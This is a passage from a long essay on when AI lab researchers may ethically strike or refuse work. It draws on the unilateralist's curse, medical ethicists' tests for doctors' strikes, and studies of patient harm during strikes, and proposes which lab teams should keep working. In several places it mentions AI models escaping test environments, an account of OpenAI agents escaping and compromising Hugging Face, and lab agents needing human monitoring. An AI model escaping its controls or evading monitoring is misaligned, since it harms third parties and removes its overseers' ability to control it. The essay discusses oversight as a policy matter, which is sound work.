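Even unselfish researchers can be wrong about whether a refusal will help. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that the risk of a harmful mistake grows with the number of people who could act alone. If each of *N* people has an independent probability *p* of mistaking a harmful action for a good one, the chance that at least one of them makes the mistake is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. The person who acts is then the one with the most optimistic estimate, even if the group's judgment is sensible on average.

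Suppose a stoppage would do more harm than good, and each of ten researchers has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it would help. The chance that it happens depends heavily on how many of them have to agree to it.

| Researchers who must agree | Chance of a harmful stoppage |
|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 65% |
| 2 of 10 | 26% |
| 3 of 10 | 7% |
| 6 of 10 | About 0.015% |

A strike that needs a majority is therefore hardly exposed to the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom and his co-authors propose majority voting as one remedy for it. They also mention the American microbiologists who agreed in 1974 to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together.

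Large numbers don't always prevent a mistaken stoppage, though. If 5,000 researchers each have a 10% chance of error, about 500 will be wrong, so a conditional pledge that takes effect at 300 signatures would almost certainly go ahead. Organisers should set the threshold as a share of everyone who could sign. The table's figures also depend on people making mistakes independently, but AI researchers read the same forecasts and talk to the same friends. If there is a 5% chance that one bad argument convinces nearly all of them, a majority vote will still produce a harmful stoppage about 5% of the time, more than 300 times as often as in the table.

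Refusing to work can also produce the unilateralist's curse in reverse. Bostrom and colleagues point out that when a project needs everyone to take part, one mistaken person can block it by refusing. Most lab employees cannot do this, because the lab would replace them. A few researchers who are exceptionally hard to replace perhaps could, so they have the most reason to consult informed people who disagree with them.

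Public warnings are more exposed to the unilateralist's curse than refusals are, since any insider can issue one. Among thousands of employees, the most alarmed will tend to speak first, and listeners should allow for that. But a rule against speaking unless most colleagues agree would have drawbacks too. Bostrom and his co-authors concede that it would apparently have told Daniel Ellsberg not to leak the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes their admission that the historical record does not clearly favour conformity. Bostrom and his co-authors answer that people may remember the successful dissenters and forget the harmful ones. Colleagues can contradict a mistaken warning, which makes it easier to correct than many other unilateral acts.

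The unilateralist's curse is at least as much of a problem for the companies. In one of the paper's examples, nineteen countries decide against cooling the planet with aerosols and a twentieth goes ahead. AI labs are in a similar position. If training a certain model is a mistake, and each of five labs independently has a 10% chance of thinking otherwise, there is a 41% chance that at least one will train it. Staff at the most optimistic lab make this less likely if they refuse to work on the model.

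A vote among current staff would not be a neutral check either. The paper notes that limiting a vote to people able to carry out a project can skew the result by excluding those who never acquired that ability because they thought the project was a bad idea. Researchers who avoided frontier labs for safety reasons, or resigned from them, would have no vote. The paper also raises the possibility of giving a say to everyone the decision affects, which for superintelligence would mean the public.

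### What remains for each aim

These objections mostly do not apply to researchers who only want to avoid taking part in wrongdoing. They are not telling the government what to do, and they can meet most of their obligations by giving notice and handing over their work. They do not need to be right about the consequences for other people, unless they are so hard to replace that leaving would wreck something valuable.

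When researchers refuse work to win a concession, the case against them depends largely on what they demand. A right to refuse, or an audit by outsiders, takes no decision away from the public. Cancelling a military contract is a harder case because a government wants the product, though the company was always free not to sell it. The main difficulty is that a determined minority might impose its judgement on colleagues who disagree. A secret ballot of the whole workforce would largely solve this.

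The objection still largely applies to researchers who want to change public policy. They may warn people and lobby like anyone else, and a short strike to demand a public vote seems defensible. A strike that continues until a legislature adopts the strikers' policy is much harder to defend in a working democracy. Someone who thinks extinction is likely and close will find this approach too slow, and might be right, but their estimate is also the most likely to be an outlier. Before joining such a strike, they would need to know that a large share of informed people, including many outside the labs, had independently reached the same conclusion.

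## When withdrawing professional work is justified

Doctors who strike also risk harming strangers for a cause those strangers may not share. Medical ethicists have debated for decades when doctors may strike, and their tests are more detailed than any developed for AI. Most of these tests make sense for AI researchers too. A few give very different answers, because doctors withhold care their patients need, while capabilities researchers withhold work they think may endanger everyone.

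### Three disputes about doctors' strikes

For *The justification for strike action in healthcare*, Essex and Weldon (2022) searched five databases and selected 23 papers that made a substantial argument for or against healthcare strikes. They found three themes: what healthcare workers owe to patients and society, what consequences a strike has, and how strikers should conduct it.

Some papers argue that doctors owe more than other workers do. Shimon Glick writes that doctors deal with human lives and voluntarily took on a commitment to the people they serve. Bob Brecher denies that medical workers have any special duty not to strike, and Erich Loewy points out that uncollected garbage can be as dangerous as untreated pneumonia. Paul Neiman thinks it is a mistake to consider only a single nurse and a single patient, because insurers, hospitals and taxpayers are also responsible for care.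 Essex and Weldon take a middle position. They think healthcare workers should put patients first, but that this duty has never been absolute and governments have to do their part.

Opponents of strikes fear that patients will die, though most studies find little effect on mortality. A harder question is whether strikers may justifiably make today's patients worse off to benefit future ones. Li and colleagues compared this to renovating a hospital, which temporarily reduces its capacity but improves care later. J. David Bleich disagreed, writing that "anticipated needs do not generate immediate, compelling obligations". If he is right, AI researchers will find it harder to justify refusing work, since the catastrophe they fear has not happened yet.

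On the third theme, conduct, almost everyone who defends strikes would keep emergency care going. Norman Daniels thought the justice of the strikers' goals mattered more than their right to bargain. Autumn Fiester, who opposed most strikes, suggested that a strike would be easier to justify if patients consented, because they would be temporarily releasing their doctors from a promise. Essex and Weldon find this theme the most promising because nobody can estimate the risks of a strike without knowing who will stop work and how.

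### Essex's framework

A year later, one of the two reviewers, Essex, turned this literature into a practical test. *A deliberative framework to assess the justifiability of strike action in healthcare* (2023) gives two conditions a strike must meet to be justified, and two questions that help decide whether it meets them.

The first condition is that the strikers must be protesting against some injustice, unfairness or threat to health. This covers pay, racism and authoritarian government, and Essex admits that "unfairness" could even cover an employer who provides no tea and coffee. Some strikes still fail to meet the condition. In 1934, French-speaking medical interns in Montreal walked out, alleging that a Jew had replaced a Catholic colleague. In 2006, Indian doctors struck for three weeks against a plan to admit more students from lower castes to state-funded colleges. These strikers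 presumably felt wronged, but a grievance must be justified as well as sincere.

The second condition is that a strike's risks be proportionate to its demands. These risks include harm to patients, to the strikers themselves and to public trust in the profession. A petty demand might justify a strike that endangers nobody, while a grave injustice can justify considerable danger. After the 2021 coup in Myanmar, doctors who refused to work under the military government put themselves and their patients at risk, and Essex thinks their refusal could have been justified. He also allows pre-emptive strikes, for example against a proposed law that would make it harder for vulnerable people to get care.

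Strikers should next consider the social and political context by asking whether the strike is legal, how the authorities will respond, whether the public supports it, whether patients can get care elsewhere, and whether a milder protest would work just as well.

The last step is to examine who will strike, how many of them, for how long, and what care will continue. If every intensive care doctor stopped work indefinitely, patients would face far more danger than in a one-day strike by junior doctors. Emergency cover is usually necessary, but Essex does not require it for a strike that barely disrupts care.

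Strikers have to repeat the assessment as events change. If more doctors join, for example, the strike becomes more dangerous and may need more cover. Essex deliberately does not weight the four parts, so two careful people can apply the framework and disagree. This is a bigger problem in AI than in medicine, because AI researchers' estimates of the danger differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

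### Stricter tests

Mpho Selemogo proposed a more demanding test in 2014, based on just war theory. It allows doctors to strike only if they meet all six conditions: a just cause, proportionate harm, a reasonable hope of success, no less disruptive option left to try, approval by a body that represents the profession, and a public declaration beforehand. Adam Roberts applied similar conditions to the junior doctors' strike in England and concluded in 2016 that it was ethical. Unlike Selemogo, he accepted disputes over pay as a just cause.

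Essex considers Selemogo's conditions too restrictive, partly because they appear to rule out strikes over pay. But *Revisiting the comparison between healthcare strikes and just war* (Brunning, 2023) quotes a passage in which Selemogo accepted such strikes where doctors' wages were so poor that they compromised public health. Selemogo's conditions would still exclude many political strikes, and probably some by very badly paid nurses.

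The American Medical Association (AMA) is stricter still. Under its ethical code, doctors should not use strikes as a bargaining tactic, though in rare circumstances they may briefly limit their availability to draw attention to a need for change. In 2023 the association's delegates asked its ethics council to consider loosening this rule. According to AMA (2026), the delegates sent back two drafts in 2025, largely because the council wanted doctors to avoid disruptive action that "could" directly compromise care. The delegates preferred "would likely", since almost any strike could harm somebody.

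AMA's *Reference Committee on Ethics and Bylaws* (2026) records that delegates returned a third draft in June 2026. The Minnesota Medical Association (MMA, 2026) called this progress but said it needed further work. The table compares that draft with the other two tests.

| Condition | Selemogo | Essex | AMA draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | A real and certain danger to public health | Injustice, unfairness or a threat to health | Mainly better patient care |
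| Harm | Not disproportionate to patients | Proportionate to the demands | Avoid strikes, because they could directly compromise care |
| Last resort | Required | Not required | Required for any disruptive action |
| Hope of success | Required | Not required | Not mentioned |
| Approval by a representative body | Required | Not required | Not mentioned |
| Public declaration | Required | Advisable | Not mentioned |

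At the same June meeting, the AMA delegates adopted a policy that doctors may, except in disasters, decline patient loads, schedules or staffing conditions that in their clinical judgement would harm patients. The delegates were therefore more willing to let doctors refuse work they consider harmful than withhold useful work to put pressure on an employer. An engineer who refuses to build a dangerous system is more like a doctor who declines an unsafe workload than a doctor on strike.

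### What doctors and AI researchers owe

Glick's argument depends on the commitment that doctors make to the people they serve. Capabilities researchers have usually made no such commitment to anyone outside their company. Robert MacDougall, whom Essex and Weldon also review, examined the main theories of doctors' special duties and concluded that these duties bind, at most, people who have voluntarily accepted the clear code or traditions of a self-regulating profession. AI research has no licensing body, and nobody has to accept a code of ethics to practise it. On MacDougall's view, then, capabilities researchers have no special professional duty to keep working.

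Safety staff are closer to doctors. Someone who agrees to watch a model for signs of dangerous behaviour has taken on a job that strangers depend on, even if they have never heard of it. Glick's argument applies fairly well to that person, licensed or not.

Bleich argued that society has a special claim on doctors because they have skills that others lack. Leading AI researchers have rare skills too, but society would want them to continue their work only if their models are likely to be safe and useful, and would otherwise want them to stop.

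Writing about nurses, James Muyskens imagined people choosing rules without knowing whether they would be nurses or patients, or what care they might need. People choosing rules for AI labs in the same way would not know whether they would work at a lab, buy its products or merely live in the same world. They would probably let capabilities researchers stop whenever they liked, but they would not want the people who monitor dangerous models to leave without warning.

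AI researchers may also have a duty that doctors usually lack. Brunning tentatively argues that healthcare workers who helped cause the problem behind a strike, for instance by endorsing cuts, may have a stronger obligation to join it. Capabilities researchers created the models they now fear, so if Brunning is right, those who contributed most have the strongest obligation to refuse, provided that refusing would help fix the problem.

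### Whether the danger is real enough

Selemogo required "a real and certain danger to the health of the population". Read literally, this would rule out every refusal over catastrophic AI risk, because nobody is certain of the danger. Essex's wording fits better because it lets strikers act against a threat.

Bleich's objection to acting on anticipated needs is also weaker for AI work than for medicine. A government can restore a neglected hospital's budget, although some patients will have suffered in the meantime. But AI researchers could not wait to strike until after AI had caused human extinction.

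Sincere fear alone is too loose a test, as the strikes in Montreal and India show. A reasonable compromise would require that many informed people, including people who are not taking part, consider the danger serious. The risk of extinction from AI meets this standard. In the 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues, between 38% and 51% of the researchers, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. They could all be wrong, but a researcher who acts on a similar estimate is acting on a view that many informed peers share.

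With a military contract, the main disagreement is usually about whether the customer's purpose is wrong, and a survey of experts cannot resolve that.

### Weighing the harm

Medical ethicists can assume that a doctor's ordinary work does good, so they ask strikers to justify interrupting it. In AI, people disagree about whether the ordinary work does good. So whichever standard people choose in the AMA delegates' dispute over "could" and "would likely", they should apply it to the work as well as to the refusal. If a refusal is wrong because it could harm someone, then training a model that could kill millions is wrong for the same reason.

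A stoppage by AI researchers also harms different people than a healthcare strike does. Chima (2013), in *Global medicine*, notes that a strike works by hurting the employer, or a third party who will put pressure on the employer. In healthcare, the third parties are often sick people with little power to apply that pressure. When capabilities researchers stop work, the third parties are mostly customers who have to wait for a better model, many of them large companies that can complain effectively. Some people who would have benefited from the new model will also lose out, perhaps including patients waiting for a new drug, but nobody can identify them.

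Doctors have a duty to the particular patients in front of them, and capabilities researchers owe nothing comparable to the unknown people who would benefit from a future model. Those people's losses still matter, because a death from a delayed treatment is as bad as a death in an emergency ward.

A doctors' strike is easier to justify when patients can go to another hospital, because it does less harm. If another lab will train the same model, a refusal by AI capabilities researchers also does less harm to customers, but it does less for safety too, and may even make things worse if the other lab is careless. Researchers who refuse work to reduce the danger therefore have to consider the possible objection that another lab will do it anyway.

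### Who wants to be protected

Selemogo expected doctors to strike for the sake of patients. Brunning observes that this makes a strike more like humanitarian intervention than self-defence, and that interveners should ask whether the people at risk want help, whether they can defend themselves, and whether some other authority has a duty to act first.

AI researchers can answer the second question fairly easily, because most people can defend themselves against a dangerous model only through politics. Governments probably have a duty to act first, and strikers should give them a fair chance to do so. The first question is the hardest. Fiester suggests asking patients for their consent, which might work on a hospital ward, but nobody can ask the whole world. Researchers could look at opinion polls, and should be worried if most people understood the risk and still wanted the labs to carry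 on.

Researchers who refuse work over extinction risk are also defending themselves, since human extinction would kill them and their families. People don't normally need permission to defend themselves, and they certainly don't need it to stop helping build what threatens them. They need much more justification if their refusal exposes other people to a new danger.

### Last resort and hope of success

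Essex and Brunning both reject the rule that a strike must be a last resort. Brunning asks why workers should wait for talks to fail if they don't expect their employer to negotiate constructively. The Google DeepMind staff whose union talks failed might agree. AI researchers also have less time than workers in most hospital disputes, since a lab can finish a training run before its employees complete a grievance procedure.

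But the rule has the sensible purpose of preventing avoidable harm. A version suited to AI would require researchers to first try any milder measure with a realistic chance of working in time. Before walking out over a rushed safety test, for example, they should at least ask managers to postpone the release, but they need not spend a year writing letters.

Hope of success is a poor general requirement for justifying a refusal to work. Brunning points out that it would let a government make any strike unjustified by announcing that it would ignore the strike. Essex adds that strikes, such as those over climate change, can have symbolic value. Researchers who only want to avoid complicity can do so even if their refusal changes nothing.

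Requiring a refusal to have a reasonable chance of success makes more sense as the danger to other people grows. Researchers can refuse with little hope of success if doing so would cause outsiders almost no harm, but if it could leave a dangerous model unmonitored, they need good reason to expect a benefit large enough to justify the risk.

### Authority and notice

Selemogo wanted a representative body to approve strikes so that a few militants could not act in the name of all doctors. AI researchers have no such body, and few belong to unions. Applied strictly, this condition would forbid nearly all collective refusals in AI, whatever their merits. A secret ballot of the staff concerned would serve much the same purpose. A group that refuses only its own work and does not claim to speak for others hardly needs a ballot.

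The AMA also tells doctors not to put undue pressure on colleagues to take part, or to punish those who decline. AI researchers could adopt this rule unchanged. It is especially important when they disagree about the risk, because a researcher bullied into a stoppage makes it larger but contributes no independent judgement.

American law requires healthcare unions to give at least ten days' notice of a strike so that hospitals can arrange care. Notice from capabilities staff would serve little purpose, since nobody is in danger when they stop training a model, and a lab could use the ten days to finish the run. Safety staff should give notice even where no law requires it, and ten days might be too short if their replacements need training. Both groups can meet the rest of Selemogo's last condition by publishing their reasons, their demands and the date they will return, without revealing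 confidential information.

### A month without capabilities work

Suppose capabilities staff at the leading American labs stop work for a month and demand progress towards an international pause, much as Abu Baker proposed. In this version, safety and security staff keep working.

The stoppage would probably fail Selemogo's test, because the danger is not certain and no representative body has approved the stoppage. The AMA draft is more permissive if "patient care" is replaced with "public safety". It lets doctors consider disruptive action that does not compromise care once milder action has failed, and the July 2026 letter to the US government could count as milder action. Under Essex's framework, the strikers have a serious grievance, a fixed end date and emergency cover, so the result depends on whether the stoppage is proportionate.

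A rough calculation gives an upper limit on the harm from waiting. Even if advanced AI would immediately end all death, a full month's delay would lead to about 5 million deaths in a world of 8 billion people. The stoppage would therefore save lives on balance if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 1,600. A researcher who puts the risk at 10% would need the stoppage to remove only 1/160 of that risk. One who puts it at 1% would need the stoppage to remove 1/16, which is a lot to expect from a month. If the benefits of AI were a hundredth as large, the required reductions would also be a hundredth as large.

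But the stoppage might also increase the risk. If it let a careless developer overtake the careful ones, it could easily raise the chance of extinction by one in 1,600, which would do more harm than the delay. For anyone who takes extinction seriously, whether the stoppage is justified therefore depends mainly on what developers outside it would do. Two researchers who both put the risk at 10% could reach opposite conclusions because one expects Chinese labs to join or fall further behind and the other expects them to catch up.

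The strikers could improve their case by recruiting staff from the less careful labs first. Demanding a vote by a fixed date, instead of progress towards a pause, would also weaken the democratic objection.

### Refusing one military contract

Suppose twenty engineers at a lab refuse to adapt a model to choose targets for air strikes. They continue all their other work, and the lab can assign other people to the contract.

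Essex's framework supports the engineers if the intended use is unjust, for example because no human would properly check the targets. Their refusal puts few people at risk, they have chosen about the mildest action that keeps them out of the work, and the government can find another supplier. Selemogo's test supports them less, since no representative body has approved the refusal. But he designed it for strikes, and this case is closer to the right to decline harmful workloads, which each engineer could use on their own judgement.

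This verdict depends on whether the use is wrong, not on any forecast about superintelligence. An engineer who thinks the chance of extinction is zero can refuse for the same reasons as a colleague who thinks it is 50%. Someone who believes the system would make air strikes more accurate and spare civilians could reasonably conclude that the refusal is a mistake, but might still defend the engineers' right to refuse, as people do with conscientious objectors.

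The engineers could also refuse for a bad reason. If they declined the contract because the customer's army admits people of a certain religion, they would be in the same position as the Montreal interns, even if their refusal did little harm.

Withdrawing work is harder to justify when somebody already relies on it. Suppose engineers maintain software that warns a military base of incoming missiles. If they stop overnight, soldiers might die before anyone can take over. The soldiers depend on the engineers much as patients in the middle of treatment depend on their doctors. The engineers may still leave the project, but they should hand it over first. For this reason, refusing a new contract is easier to justify than abandoning an existing one.

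### A walkout by a safety team

In the third case, managers shorten the safety tests on a new model to release it sooner. The lab's whole safety team walks out for a week in protest. Its members normally test new models and monitor the ones already in use.

They may have the best grievance of the three groups. They know from their own work that the testing was inadequate, so their case doesn't depend on a disputed forecast or a judgement about foreign policy. Yet the walkout would probably fail all three medical tests, because the team is withholding protection from people who need it.

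Fiester accuses striking doctors of using harm to patients to pressure employers. Brunning replies that most strikers intend only to deprive their bosses of labour, and that any harm to patients is a side effect. That defence suits capabilities researchers, since their employer loses progress whether or not anyone else suffers. It is harder to apply to the safety team, because if managers give in out of fear of running a model that nobody is watching, the walkout works through the danger to the public.

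The danger of a safety team's walkout depends on how much monitoring continues. Suppose the team normally catches two serious incidents a month, such as a model trying to break out of its test environment, and that these occur at random. If everyone leaves for a week and the lab carries on as usual, there is a 37% chance that at least one incident goes unnoticed. If a third of the team stays and can still catch four out of five incidents, the chance falls to about 9%. These numbers are invented, but keeping a small part of the team at work could plausibly remove most of the risk. Chima recommends that health workers and employers agree on minimum service levels, and a safety team could negotiate these before any dispute begins.

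Whether a safety team can walk out without endangering anyone depends largely on how the lab reacts. When anaesthetists strike, hospitals postpone operations because surgeons cannot safely operate without them. A safety team's walkout could be just as safe if the lab suspended training and took its riskiest models offline whenever the team was absent. But a lab can keep training and selling models that nobody is checking. Managers who have just cut short a safety test are unlikely to take these precautions, so a walkout is most dangerous at the labs where the team has the most reason to protest.

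The team would do better to refuse to approve the new model while continuing to monitor the old ones. It would then be refusing to take part in a release it considers unsafe, as American doctors may now refuse an unsafe schedule, and people who depend on the existing models would stay protected. Managers might release the new model anyway, but only without the team's approval, and some of the team would then need to monitor it.

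## Who is harmed when professionals stop work

A safety team that refuses to approve a new model but keeps monitoring the old ones assumes that the public will be safe as long as the right people stay at work. Striking doctors and nurses usually assume the same, and researchers have studied the results of their strikes since the 1970s.

### Deaths in hospital

*The impact of health care strikes on patient mortality* (Essex, Weldon and colleagues, 2022) combined 14 studies covering about 1.8 million admissions and 20,000 deaths. Each study compared death rates in hospital during a strike with rates at other times. Patients were 0.91 times as likely to die during strikes, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.63 to 1.31, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 37% fall to a 31% rise. About 1.2% of patients died in the comparison periods, so a 31% rise would mean nearly four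 extra deaths per 1,000 admissions.

Essex and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as very low. Many of the studies recorded little about how many staff stopped work, which patients still came or what care continued. The strikes lasted from one day to 250 days, and some caused little disruption. During one in England in 2012, more than 90% of hospitals in the London area worked normally. Results also varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular strike. Three other studies counted deaths across whole populations, in Los Angeles, Jerusalem and Croatia, and found no significant increase either. The evidence supports the reviewers' conclusion that health workers can strike without raising mortality, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

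Nurses' strikes in New York State had worse results. Gruber and Kleiner (2010), in *Do Strikes Kill?*, studied 50 strikes at 43 hospitals between 1983 and 2004. They compared each hospital with itself at other times of the year and with other hospitals in the same region. Normally, 1.86% of patients died in hospital within ten days of admission. During a strike, the rate rose by 0.36 percentage points, or 19.4%. The final version (Gruber and Kleiner, 2012) revised this increase to 18.3%. By the earlier estimate, the strikes caused the deaths of 138 of the 38,228 patients admitted during them. Patients admitted during strikes were no sicker than usual and had about as many procedures, so the most likely explanation for the extra deaths is worse care rather than less care.

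This finding is compatible with the combined result, whose confidence interval comfortably includes an 18% increase. It deserves more weight than the findings of most of the other studies because the comparison was more careful. Nurses are probably the hospital staff who most resemble a lab's monitoring team. Gruber and Kleiner write that they "serve as the surveillance system of hospitals", since they notice when a patient gets worse.

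### Harm short of death

*The impact of strike action on patient morbidity* (Essex, Milligan and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 15 studies of other effects on patients. Seven found no clear effect, four had mixed results, three found harm and one found an improvement. The clearest harm came from a five-month nurses' strike in Kenya, when the number of fully vaccinated infants fell by 56.9%. Religious clinics vaccinated far more infants than usual during the strike. The study did not record whether more children caught the diseases that the vaccines prevent. Most of the studies were weak. Of the 13 that the reviewers scored for quality, only four got six or more points out of nine.

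Recent evidence from South Korea is more worrying. In February 2024, over 90% of the country's trainee doctors resigned in protest at a government plan to admit 2,000 more medical students a year. *Health system disruption and oncologic consequences* (Song, Kim and Park, 2025) covers patients with bowel cancer at two national university hospitals. Among those who had surgery as their first treatment, the median wait rose from 30 days to 52, and the share with complications afterwards rose from 12% to 28%. The hospitals may have referred more of the early cases elsewhere, which would explain part of the increase, and a smaller share of the complications were severe. Even so, some people waited three weeks longer for a cancer operation, and a study of deaths in hospital over a few months would probably miss any effect on their survival.

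### Why death rates can stay level

Hospitals prepare for strikes by postponing planned operations, discharging patients who are well enough to leave, and asking senior doctors to cover for junior ones. Postponing operations can reduce deaths for a while, because surgery kills some patients. When doctors in Los Angeles slowed their work in 1976, deaths from planned surgery fell while deaths linked to emergency-room transfers rose, according to Gruber and Kleiner's summary of the research.

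When some professionals stop work, their colleagues can cover for them well. *Industrial action and emergency department attendances in England, 2022–2024* (Wyatt, Mohammed and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3.9 million visits to 20 emergency departments. Visits were 12.6% shorter when resident doctors, who are still in training, went on strike, and 5.6% shorter when consultants, the most senior doctors, went on strike. On the four days when both groups struck, visits were 7.2% longer. Each group could apparently cover for the other, but the remaining staff struggled to cover for both.

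*Evaluating the impact of NHS strikes on patient flow through emergency departments* (Garner, Ashcroft and colleagues, 2025) found a similar improvement at a large hospital in north-west England. Patients who needed a bed spent a median of 13 hours in the emergency department on strike days, compared with 18 hours on other days. Garner and colleagues think postponing operations freed beds. Wyatt and colleagues found that cuts in planned care did not explain the shorter visits in their larger sample, and much of the improvement remains unexplained. Neither study measured deaths. Strikes also led the health service to cancel about a million appointments in two years, and Garner and colleagues say hospitals could not keep running as they did on strike days.

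Deaths in a hospital can also fall because fewer people go there. In 2016 and 2017, Kenyan doctors struck for 100 days. Nurses then struck for 151 days, and clinical officers, who do much of the work of doctors, struck for 20. *The impact of the nurses’, doctors’ and clinical officer strikes on mortality* (Kaguthi, Nduba and Adam, 2020) compared three public hospitals with a church hospital whose staff did not join the national strikes. Deaths fell significantly during the doctors' strike, even after adjusting for the number of patients, but did not change significantly during the other two. The paper suggests that less crowded wards may have allowed better care.

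Their figures for the largest hospital, Kenyatta National in Nairobi, are less encouraging. On its medical and surgical wards, deaths fell from 4,148 in the year before the strikes to 2,973 in the year of the strikes, but the number of patients fell faster, from 28,264 to 17,701. So the share of patients who died rose from 14.7% to 16.8%, perhaps because people with milder illnesses stayed away. Nobody knows how many people died at home, because Kenya had no death registry that could show it.

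Meanwhile, deaths rose at the church hospital, which took in many people who would normally have gone to public hospitals. Essex describes another study of a faith-based hospital during the doctors' strike, when the public system had no emergency cover. Staff opened an extra ward but still had to turn people away, and children who came during the strike were four to eight times as likely to die as those who came at other times.

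The Korean resignations had similarly uneven effects. *Changes in Patient Characteristics and Early Clinical Outcomes Among Emergency Department–Admitted Inpatients* (Lee and Moon, 2026) covers a large hospital in Seoul. The odds of dying within 48 hours of admission were 81% higher after the resignations, allowing for patients' age, sex and existing illnesses. The odds of dying during the whole hospital stay did not change significantly. But emergency visits had fallen from 45,525 to 18,020, and the hospital was transferring more patients elsewhere, so Lee and Moon do not take the overall result as proof that the hospital had coped.

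*The association of nationwide trainee doctor mass resignations in South Korea* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) found no increase in deaths at the main hospital on the island of Jeju, although nearly all its trainees had left. This is somewhat more reassuring, because patients could not easily go to a hospital elsewhere. But admissions fell by about nine a day, and Kim and colleagues worry that patients with several illnesses were not getting care they needed.

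### Strikes during an Ebola outbreak

In an epidemic, a strike can harm people who are not patients. In July 2026, workers fighting an Ebola outbreak in the east of the Democratic Republic of Congo stopped work over wages the authorities had not paid since May. The first strikers included surveillance, outreach and burial teams, according to AJMC's *Ebola Cases Top 1700 as Unpaid Health Workers Strike* (2026). CIDRAP's *Ebola workers strike as CDC head says agency’s response will last months* reports that some also complained of inadequate equipment.

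On 13 July, protesters including epidemiologists, case investigators and gravediggers closed a hospital and blocked the road to it, according to Associated Press' *Dozens at Ebola treatment center in northeast Congo go on strike* (2026). Twelve days later, a strike by doctors, nurses and security staff largely paralysed a treatment centre in Bunia, allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026) reports. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes an official saying the pay problem was "being resolved" and the backlog should clear within days. By then Ebola had infected more than 100 health workers.

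Confirmed cases rose from 1,708 to 2,973 between 8 and 24 July, and deaths from 580 to 1,309. These figures cannot show how many deaths the strikes caused, because the disease was already spreading fast. They may also be too low, since some of the people who find and count cases were on strike. But the strikes very probably did some harm, because cases were doubling about every 20 days. At that rate, ten infections that investigators missed could become about 80 within two months.

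### Who a stoppage at a lab could harm

Several groups outside a frontier lab could suffer if its staff stopped work:

- people who use its models, and people whom others could harm with them, if monitoring, security or incident response lapsed
- organisations that rely on the models every day, if faults took longer to fix
- people who would have benefited from medical or scientific results that arrive late
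- everyone, if less careful developers gained ground.

The most immediate danger is a lapse in monitoring or security, which could harm even people who have never used the lab's products. When OpenAI's agents escaped, they compromised another company, Hugging Face. The damage could also outlast the strike, as with a missed Ebola case. If thieves copied a model's weights, the files that contain everything it has learned, the lab could not get them back when its security staff returned.

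A good record in hospitals offers little reassurance about rare disasters. Suppose a stoppage without adequate cover at a lab raised the chance of a catastrophe from one in 1,000 to one in 100. Ninety-nine in a hundred such stoppages would still pass without a catastrophe, so people might conclude that monitoring hardly mattered. Even after 14 stoppages without a catastrophe, the risk per stoppage could still be as high as 19%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

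Organisations that rely on a model are in a better position than hospital patients because many could switch to a competitor's, though some could not do so quickly. A clinic that uses a model to sort urgent messages would need to test a replacement before trusting it. If the model failed during a strike, the clinic's staff would have to sort the messages themselves.

Delays to science are harder to measure. The Korean resignations are a small example. *Korea's 2024 reduction in medical research output amid physician residents' resignation* (Yoo, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the country published less medical research after them. In AI, suppose a future model would help discover a drug that saves 12,000 lives a year. If a month's stoppage delayed the drug by a month, 1,000 people would die whom the drug could have saved. The real delay would probably be shorter, because scientists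 could keep using existing models and clinical trials take up much of drug development time. But a better model might speed up many drugs at once, so the total loss could still be large.

Emergency cover at one lab can remove most of the danger to people who already depend on its models, but it does not reduce the danger from less careful developers. That danger depends mostly on who joins the stoppage, as the competition argument for staying implies.

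### Emergency cover, team by team

Hospitals know roughly which patients will die without care. AI labs have less experience to draw on, but they can likewise ask whether anyone outside the company would be in danger if a task stopped tonight. The table applies this test to the main teams.

| Team | Work it could stop | Work it should continue |
|---|---|---|
| Model training | New training runs and experiments | Shutting down current runs and storing the models securely |
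| Monitoring | Research on new detection methods | Watching released models, and AI agents inside the lab, day and night |
| Security | Preparing systems for new products | Protecting model weights and users' data, and fixing serious flaws |
| Incident response | Training exercises and routine reports | Staying on call, with authority to shut a model down |
| Service operations | Launches and expansion | Keeping existing models running |
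| Evaluation | Tests that would clear a new model for release | Tests after an incident or a change to a released model |
| Alignment research | Long-term research and work on unreleased models | Correcting dangerous behaviour in released models |

Capabilities staff can therefore stop almost all their work, while security and incident response staff can stop very little. The law also requires some duties. In California, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, so someone has to be at work to notice and report it.

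If researchers walk out and leave AI agents running experiments in the lab, capabilities work will continue with fewer people watching it. Strikers should stop the agents they are responsible for before they leave, if their managers agree. If managers want the agents to keep running, the lab will need more monitoring staff on duty than the table indicates.

Keeping two people on watch at all times during a strike requires 336 hours of work a week, or eight to nine people working 40 hours each. Allowing for illness, a monitoring team of 30 might keep ten people doing their whole jobs while 20 strike. In the United States, this would be safer than having all 30 do a third of their jobs, because employees who refuse only part of their work usually lose their legal protection.

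The hospital studies also suggest that two teams that can stand in for each other should not strike on the same days, because English emergency departments coped when one group of doctors stopped work but not when both did. For instance, research leads who know how to run the monitoring system could cover for striking monitors one week and strike the next.

Labs should also be wary of last-minute substitutes. New York hospitals that hired replacement nurses during strikes admitted as many patients as usual, but mortality rose about as much as in other strikes. A lab might use contractors, who would not know its systems, or its own AI agents, which would be a poor replacement for people whose job is to check whether agents are misbehaving. Gruber and Kleiner also describe research on a tyre factory where defects became especially common when replacement workers and returning strikers worked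 together, which is a reason to plan the handover at the end of a strike as carefully as the one at the start.

Long strikes need more cover than short ones. Deaths did not rise in one Korean emergency department during a junior doctors' strike in 2020. However, in *Changes in Emergency Department Performance during Strike of Junior Physicians in Korea*, Sim, Choi and Jeong (2021) thought the department would obviously have found it difficult to keep going for much longer. Song and colleagues suspect that tired staff contributed to the extra complications among cancer patients in 2024. Organisers of a month-long strike at a lab could rotate the people who provide cover so that nobody works nights for the whole month.

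Before the strike, organisers and managers should also agree in writing on which emergencies would bring strikers back. A model escaping its controls or a theft of model weights would qualify, but a missed launch date would not. Someone both sides trust should have the power to recall strikers, because managers have a reason to exaggerate emergencies and strikers have a reason to play them down.

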